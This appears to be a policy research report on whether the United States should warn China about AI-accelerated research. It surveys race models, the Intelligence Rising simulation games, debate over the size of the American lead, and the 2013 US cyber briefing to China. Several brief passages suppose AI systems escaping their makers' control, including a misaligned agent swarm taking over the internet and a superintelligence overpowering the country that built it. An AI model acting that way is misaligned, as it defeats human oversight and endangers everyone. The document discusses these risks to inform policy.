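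| **Time allowed** | About four months from the announcement of the Soviet atomic test to Truman's decision | About five years from Glassboro to the treaty | About two and a half years from renunciation to signature, with little effort to build checks |
| **Belief about American intentions** | Moscow assumed an intensive American effort and would probably have suspected a trick | Suspicious at first, then confident that limits also served American interests | Programme staff assumed that the Americans were cheating; the leaders' view is uncertain |

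## What race models and simulation games say about information

In a mathematical model of a race, economists can change what each side knows and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with a historical case such as Truman's 1950 announcement. Their results seem to conflict. In some models, rivals who learn each other's capabilities take more risks. In others, rivals can hold back only if each can see what the other is doing.

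### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system fails, the disaster affects everyone.

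The size of *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 2, the most capable team possible starts 2 points ahead of the least capable, while skipping every precaution adds only 1 point.

Enmity, written *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

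Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium in each of three settings, meaning a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. The settings are easiest to follow with two teams, enmity 1 and *µ* = 2.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe. The gain and the loss balance when

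$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

With these numbers *s* is 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, its best safety level is *x* / (1 + *e*), which is half its capability here. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, the average for the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and a third of races end in disaster.

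Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities. The leader only has to go fast enough to stop the other team from trying to overtake. Call its lead Δ. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its victory would be worth at most that much. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It gives up the chase when

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

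The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%, but with a lead of 1 or more the leader can be completely safe. Three-quarters of these races have a lead below 1, and their average chance of disaster is 5/9. The risk over all races is therefore 3/4 × 5/9, or about 42%.

The second column of results below uses lower enmity and gives skill less importance.

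| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster with *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Risk of disaster with *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Knowledge can raise the risk. In these examples, teams that don't know how strong they are already act as safely as possible, so a team that learns it is strong can't become any safer. But a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk.

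The order of the last two rows depends on when the winner is reckless. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless when the two teams are close. When skill matters a great deal, two close teams are more common than two weak ones, so openness is more dangerous. When there is less enmity and skill matters less, openness can be safer, as in the second column.

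A domestic warning resembles the step from the first row to the second, because a government learns something about its own strength. Disclosure resembles the step from the second row to the third. In the first column, the first step adds 33 percentage points of risk and the second adds only about 8. The comparison is loose because both teams in the model learn the same amount, whereas a warning informs one rival. Governments in 2026 also know more about their own AI industries than teams in the first row know about their own strength. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the first row, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

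A warning might also change enmity. Suppose it persuades both sides that a disaster would be much worse than coming second, so that *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 while *µ* stays at 2. The risk with both capabilities known is then 23%, down from 33% before disclosure. A warning that reveals only the lead would not have this possible benefit.

### When a small lead decides the race

In that model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

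$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-m\,d)}$$

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to win. Close races are most dangerous when *m* is high, because a small sacrifice of safety can then decide the result. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. As *m* approaches zero, neither state takes any risk. States that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

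So Armstrong's result for bitter rivals holds in highly decisive races but can reverse in others. News of AI acceleration could make both governments think the race is more decisive, because if AI improves AI, a lead of a few months may look like enough to settle it. A warning that also described the bottlenecks would weaken that impression. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that hype about fast, certain progress may add needless risk.

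Their best example of changing decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the Americans raised spending sharply. But Hitler's armies had overrun much of Europe in the meantime, so greater certainty explains only part of the increase.

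The four cases they use to illustrate the effects of information are less convincing. They count the space race as a dangerous public contest between close rivals, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case in which hiding a capability avoided a race. But South Africa was not competing to build the first bomb. They also suggest that the Soviet Union could have prevented an American missile build-up by credibly revealing its capabilities. That might have worked, but mainly by correcting the false belief in a missile gap. States in the model do not make this kind of mistake, because they know the true range of possible capabilities.

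In the basic race model, only the winner's safety matters. An extension in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster fits AI better, because American and Chinese laboratories both run powerful systems long before anyone wins. In this version, each state benefits less from its own caution, so both take more risks. The basic model may therefore understate the danger.

### Choosing a speed again and again

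In both of these models, states choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, each of two firms can slow down, see whether the other does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers know how to control, advances at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

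Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *b* the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If both firms race, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g* than if both pace, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). Against this they must set the effective hazard, λ, the steady chance of disaster per unit of time that would do as much damage as the changing risk of a race. Firms that start level at the threshold do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when

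$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(a-b)$$

Take *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.20, with time in years. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so pacing together is better once the hazard reaches 0.05 a year. If the hazard is 0.08 and the firms discount future profits at 0.5 a year, pacing is worth 2.22 times a firm's current annual profit and racing is worth 2.08 times.

But firms that would both be better off pacing can still end up racing. If its rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows down loses all the profit growth from its own capability and doesn't get a slower rival in return. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.15 in this example. Below 0.05, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 0.15, only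 pacing is an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

A warning that raised both governments' estimate of the hazard from 0.03 to 0.08 would therefore make restraint possible, but they would still have to persuade each other that they meant to slow down. An estimate of 0.20 would give each a reason to slow down even if the other kept racing.

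US policymakers will dislike two features of the pacing equilibrium. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. And if safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it in danger for too long. Early news of AI acceleration is therefore more useful for restraint than late news, if the hazard is already high enough for pacing to work.

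Fudenberg and Koh tentatively suggest applying this to states. The numbers would then change, because governments care about security as well as money and may mind a rival's gains almost as much as they value their own. If *b* in the example rises to 0.28, pacing together is better once the hazard reaches 0.01, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.15. Bitter rivals would have more to gain from mutual restraint but could still easily fail to achieve it.

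### Why a delay in seeing internal models matters

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. They then add a fixed lag, *L*, before a new model becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk.

A firm that secretly abandons pacing gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, and keeps that lead once the rival races too. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.08 above the threshold, cheating is worth 2.18 if the lag is six months, slightly less than the 2.22 from pacing. If the lag is a year, cheating is worth 2.26 and pacing collapses. The longest lag the firms can tolerate is about nine months. That figure depends entirely on invented numbers, but a long enough lag makes pacing collapse whenever the hazard lies between the two limits. When the hazard is at or above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. Joint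 racing is also an equilibrium, however short the lag.

The model probably understates the problem for AI acceleration, because it assumes that a hidden AI system does nothing until its release. In a real laboratory, the system could already be helping to build its successor, so a cheater could gain more during the lag than the model allows. The system's makers could also already be losing control of it.

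Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

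In an extended version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. Both firms race to disaster if they have little trust in each other, and very probably stop if they have a great deal. In between, either can happen, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can safely wait and stop second, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Governments that moderately distrust each other might therefore gain nothing from a slow or partial exchange of information.

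### Why the models disagree

Armstrong's teams and the states in Emery-Xu's model choose only once, so being careful can't lead a rival to be careful in return. They use what they know about the gap between them to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models keep watching their rival's conduct and can respond if it slows down or secretly speeds up.

A single warning mostly gives information about the gap between the two countries, and that information soon goes out of date. China would learn that American research had sped up, and perhaps roughly how far ahead it was, but not whether the Americans slowed down the following month. The formal case for openness is therefore a case for steady observation by both sides. A government that revealed its lead and then let the other side see nothing more could make a close race more dangerous without making restraint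 any easier.

A warning can still start the exchange that leads to regular observation. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information might play a different role if states could make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour. None of these models includes the choice a government with a domestic warning faces, which is whether to speak first when its rival has promised nothing.

### Laggards that give up

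Older research gives a more hopeful reason to reveal a lead. In patent race models from the 1980s, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, firms watch their rivals' progress, and one that falls far behind may stop trying. Learning that AI acceleration works raises a rival's estimate of its own chance of success, but if success means arriving first, learning that it is far behind lowers that estimate.

Giving up makes most sense when second place is worth little and losing is tolerable, as it is for a company that can sell something else after losing a patent race. A state that expects a rival to dominate it has no such alternative, and second place may still be worth a great deal if it prevents that domination. For example, the Soviet Union continued its atomic bomb program after the United States had built a bomb.

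*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work led by Stafford found that a larger gap between rivals reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. Telling a friendly competitor that it is far behind may therefore calm the race, while telling a bitter enemy the same thing may intensify it.

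People who fall behind in experiments do not reliably give up either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who lagged in a simplified race tended to choose unsafe development. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict those choices once the researchers controlled for their position and how the game had gone so far. People took fewer risks when the greatest possible personal risk was high, but many still chose the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game are poor stand-ins for a government with ministries and weeks to think, but the result is a reason to doubt that a Chinese leader who heard about a long American lead would calmly accept defeat.

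### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Both race models that include enmity set the harm from a rival's victory between zero and the harm from a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows an uncontrolled superintelligence to harm a state more than winning would benefit it. In its model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. The researchers assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

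The result depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how costly they think losing control would be. Four situations can follow:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe looks so costly that each state prefers to pause whatever the other does.
- In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, and both prefer a joint pause to a joint race.
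- In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.
- In "Preemption", both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues find that expecting greater harm from losing control favours pausing, while certainty that superintelligence is possible favours racing. A warning about AI acceleration is likely to increase both. The model doesn't determine which effect is stronger, because that depends on how the rival's leaders interpret the message. It suggests that evidence of danger should be at least as detailed and easy to check as evidence of success.

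American officials could also see internal evidence of danger and pause while Chinese officials had seen nothing to alarm them. The result would look much like Subversion. This is a reason to share the evidence before slowing down, or at the same time.

A large gap in the model is how China's leaders weigh losing control against losing to the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite growing public and expert concern as a sign that a pause is becoming more plausible, but surveys of Americans and open letters by researchers are little evidence of what those leaders think. Roussel and colleagues also recognise that checking compliance is a separate obstacle, which the model does not solve.

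### What happened in Intelligence Rising

Simulation games replace the rational players in these models with people. The longest series of games on AI races is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a role-playing exercise at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play.

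Players usually form four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, and either one technology company from each country or two large American ones. Each turn, a team picks up to two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others will do that turn. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. Teams have scores for their budget and for their military, cyber and diplomatic power. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", a technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

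In the games, secrecy rarely kept discoveries safe for long, and theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. This agrees with the record of atomic espionage. Often one side led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the side behind in research could steal its way back into the race. A theft on the last turn could suddenly upset the balance, and in some games it led to attacks or hurried negotiations.

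When teams made all their research public, a race between the companies almost always followed. In quite a few games, the losing side learned of the leader's project from public research or spying, which was enough to frighten it without an official warning, and attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

Agreements to slow down were rare, and players often broke them. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and the more effort players had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated anyway. Some teams signed a treaty in public but secretly continued the banned research. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a good ending was most likely when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.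 That fits Fudenberg and Koh's emphasis on continuous observation.

No team delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already worked on AI or its risks, so they almost certainly knew about the danger.

These games are weak evidence of what governments would do. The rules reward winning and explicitly let teams act in secret and cheat on a treaty, so it isn't surprising that players do. Nobody can punish a team that cheats on the last turn, which makes cheating more tempting than it would be between states that expect to deal with each other for decades. Each turn also covers about two years, which is too long to show how a rival would respond to a lead of a few months.

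The organisers acknowledge other problems. The same three people helped design the games, facilitated them, decided whether bold moves succeeded and wrote up the results. They often compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They ran the game mainly to teach people about AI risk, and found many players through groups already interested in the subject. None of the games with a recorded location took place in China, and the people playing China's leaders may have had little idea how those leaders think.

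Above all, the organisers never compared similar games with and without an official warning. To learn the effect of disclosure, they would have to run the same scenario many times and have the leading government warn its rival in half of them.

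## Preserving a lead or slowing down together

American policymakers have to estimate the size of their lead, which economists can choose when they model races, and decide what to do with it. Some writers want the United States to keep its lead over China, widen it if possible, and negotiate later from strength, while others want both countries to slow down soon. They disagree about how long the lead will last, what it can achieve, whether China would keep an agreement, and whether losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China. Few of them discuss a domestic warning directly, but their answers affect what the United States should tell China.

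### How large the lead is and how long it might last

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best American ones. In May, Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), estimated the gap in model intelligence at several months or more. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release, finds an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Unreleased models matter most for AI acceleration because companies can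 use them in research before outsiders see them.

American companies have so many more chips than Chinese ones that the gap ought to be wider. The think tank IFP estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that they gain more, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and copy proven techniques.

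The lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese companies can learn from American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut what distillers collect by 90–99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, which makes up most of the work in AI research.

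Anthropic argues in its paper that Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres, and distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, had already told the Senate that, of the factors Washington could control, access to chips affected the gap most. Anthropic's paper cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

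The 24-month target is still ambitious because, if IFP is right, ending distillation completely would bring the lead only to about 13 months. To reach 24 months, the gap in chips would have to keep growing, or American AI would have to speed up American research enough to pull ahead. Anthropic expects both, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research. A domestic warning would be evidence that AI has begun to speed up American research in this way. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

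### What a lead can buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping the lead in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the American government to lead a heavily guarded national project. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the government spend some months on safety, and that it could promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits once the United States was clearly winning.

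Because of the commitment problem, this offer would come when China had least reason to believe it. The project might not even get that far, because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage it first.

Later advocates of a lead put more weight on safety. In January 2026, Amodei argued that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). In its May paper, Anthropic warned that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead.

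In November Anthropic said it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend). If every leading American company did the same and Chinese companies kept going at full speed, one six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months, so the lead would cover only four to eight such delays.

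A national lead also gives a company little room to slow down if its closest competitor is American. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how a company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

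Miles Brundage worries about this kind of corner-cutting. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that treating AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies makes both corner-cutting and an attack on Taiwan more likely. He wanted Western countries to develop AI in a way that others would not see as a threat. It follows from his argument that a warning should come with reassurance and without boasts of a lead, though he was not writing about a domestic warning.

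The history of nuclear negotiations gives mixed support to the claim that a lead gives a negotiator more leverage. Neither Byrnes nor Baruch could use the American monopoly on the bomb to secure an agreement, but fear of competing with American electronics may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences.

Some writers doubt that reaching AGI first would bring such a large advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the supposed strategic advantages "unspecified", and Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. President Trump disagrees. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If the winner would gain little, China has less to fear from a warning and the United States has less to lose by slowing down.

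### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's main assumption for the sake of argument, and they think a race would be dangerous even if it provoked no preventive attack.

An AI system that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it, if its makers lost control. It would give its owner a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since slower progress would let rivals catch up or intervene. Fast improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals. A race would also push them to work quickly and in secret, so even winning might destroy the democracy they had set out to protect.

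Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that second description to the American companies. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, with 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race, give 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to one that holds back alone. If *r* is again the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is better when

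$$10r > 2r + 1(1-r)$$

That works out at *r* above 1/9, or about 11%, so a government would need very little trust in its rival.

The result depends on the assumption that a state values a lone victory at only 2. A state that thought superintelligence was easy to control might value a lone victory above 10, and would then race whatever its rival did.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government rationally races. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building one below 10%, or if new evidence raised the chance of losing control above 20%. Some people would hold back even at the original odds because they think human extinction is far worse than defeat.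 The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that even slavery under the Nazis was better than a chance of ending mankind.

The records behind a domestic warning could change a government's estimate of that first chance, and a rival's estimate too if the government shared them. Katzke and Futerman say that governments need a mutual understanding of the dangers. They do not explicitly recommend sharing such records, but it is fair to infer that a government could hardly create that understanding while hiding its best evidence.

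They are confident that states could check compliance with an agreement because they expect superintelligence to need enormous data centres. They concede that better algorithms could substantially reduce the computing power required. AI acceleration would produce better algorithms, so compliance might become harder to check the longer governments waited.

### Whether China would hold back

Chinese leaders have spoken publicly in favour of caution. At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". That July the premier, Li Qiang, warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Most American proposals to slow down come with limits on chips, so Li's worry makes it hard to persuade Beijing to accept them.

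The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised an earlier Amodei essay in neutral terms, but they too described "a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies" as central to his international proposals.

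Chinese nuclear strategists have a further reason for suspicion. Katzke and Futerman report that they emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. An American lead large enough to end that vulnerability would threaten China's security even if Washington promised never to exploit the lead.

American progress has already alarmed some people in China. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to selected partners. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst then wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic's paper quotes the remark as a sign of how far ahead the United States is, but it could equally be an argument for a Chinese crash programme.

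Washington would need to verify even a sincere Chinese promise to slow down. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira that nobody yet has the technology to do this with confidence. Harris also rules out a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident has killed many people.

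ChinaTalk argues that the United States may not need a promise. If Chinese companies depend on following American ones, they will slow down when the Americans do, whatever their government says. American companies would also lose less of their lead than one might expect by using fewer chips, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. IFP's 13 months for a sixteenfold difference in computing power, or four doublings, works out at roughly 3.25 months per doubling. By that rough arithmetic, American companies that halved the computing power used for new models would lose about 3.25 months, or between a third and a half of a lead of seven to nine months.

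ChinaTalk also considers requiring companies to hold finished models longer before release. An extra six months' wait would deprive Chinese companies of about six months' worth of new models to learn from. But AI acceleration happens inside the laboratories, so delaying releases would not slow it. The delay would also hide American progress from Beijing for longer, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The whole argument would weaken if Chinese models began to speed up Chinese research on their own.

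### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, according to Fortune (2026). The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison), but did not call for a stop or a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone, a claim ChinaTalk disputes.

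*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, reports that the statement also says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories had therefore made part of a warning public before any government did. An international effort of this kind would probably need China, which would want to know why the tools were urgent. That points towards an official warning, though this is an inference from the request.

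Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He asked every leading company to give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. He also asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support. He did not ask anyone to halt training.

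He asked for less from China and in stages. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could follow. The New Indian Express describes a full pause as the last of his four levels. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips from China and act against theft and distillation. He said American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones were free to advance.

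Amodei thought that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, but he expected a wider American lead to allow negotiated limits over three to five years. The narrow agreements could come sooner, but the speed limit, which is most relevant to AI acceleration, might come too late.

The New Indian Express makes a related complaint, that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Using the race model by Roussel and colleagues, it treats the essay as a case of Subversion, where only the leader pauses. On its reading of the model, the way out is for the laggard to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not achieve that. The complaint is a little unfair, because the outcome in the model also depends on the gap between the two states, which chip controls might widen.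 But the newspaper is right that Amodei proposes to tell China little.

Amodei (2026) kept to this course in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents, supported export controls, and rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposed that American law limit how quickly AI can build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on the scale he describes need rules that extend beyond a single coalition and checks that can work between rivals who have little trust in each other.

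### What each position would tell Beijing

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Anthropic and Brundage both expect a close race to make companies careless. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and Anthropic supports safety talks between American and Chinese experts. Many undecided people would at least prepare for a slowdown. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for immediately building the means to slow automated research, but leaves open whether using them would do more good than harm.

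*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, makes the clearest call to raise AI acceleration with Beijing. It suggests that official talks could expand to cover loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The table's second column gives what advocates of each position say, and the third gives an inference from it.

| Position | What its advocates say | What this implies for a domestic warning | A finding that should change their minds |
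|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead and bargain later | Talk to Chinese experts about safety, and negotiate from a large lead | Share evidence of danger, but say little about the lead or its causes until it is secure | The lead cannot grow beyond a few months, or companies do not spend it on safety |
| Slow American companies within the lead | Share incident data and seek narrow agreements first | Tell China about failures of control before discussing research speed | Inspectors can reliably measure research speed in both countries |
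| Slow down together | Build a shared understanding of the dangers | Warn early and include evidence that China can test | China's leaders accept the danger and race anyway, or control proves easy |
| Slow down without an agreement | The United States can regulate alone and probably keep its lead | A warning is optional, since the slowdown does not depend on China's answer | Chinese models keep improving at full speed after American companies slow down |

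Anthropic's six-week delay will not settle the last of these questions, because Chinese companies can keep learning from OpenAI's and Google's models while Anthropic waits.

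## What the United States and China have told each other

In December 2013 two American officials went to Beijing and, for the first time, explained to the Chinese government how the United States meant to use its cyber weapons. The briefing is the closest precedent between the two countries for an official warning about AI acceleration, because the officials were describing a secretive, fast-growing capability to a rival that believed it was behind. American officials hoped to calm China and persuade it to be more open in return.

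### The cyber briefing and what came back

Christopher Painter of the State Department and Eric Rosenbach of the Pentagon gave the briefing. According to The Washington Times (2014), they described American doctrine and the structure of the Pentagon's cyber forces and summarized those forces' operations, but disclosed nothing classified. They argued that, without more openness, each country could misread the other's actions in cyberspace.

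The United States briefed China to reassure it about the Pentagon's plan to more than triple its cyber force, to 6,000 people by the end of 2016. The New York Times' *U.S. Tries Candor to Assure China on Cyberattacks* revealed the briefing in April 2014 and reported that American officials had also hoped for a similar briefing in return, on the Chinese military units they suspected of attacking American companies.

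China never gave a briefing of its own, and its officials repeated their public denial of large-scale cyber spying. On 8 April 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, told Chinese officers in Beijing, "We've urged China to do the same" (*Remarks by Secretary Hagel in a Question-And-Answer Session*, 2014). Cyberattacks from China had become more frequent in the year since President Obama complained about them to Xi Jinping. Part of that year came before the American briefing, so the increase doesn't show that the briefing made things worse, but there is no sign of restraint either.

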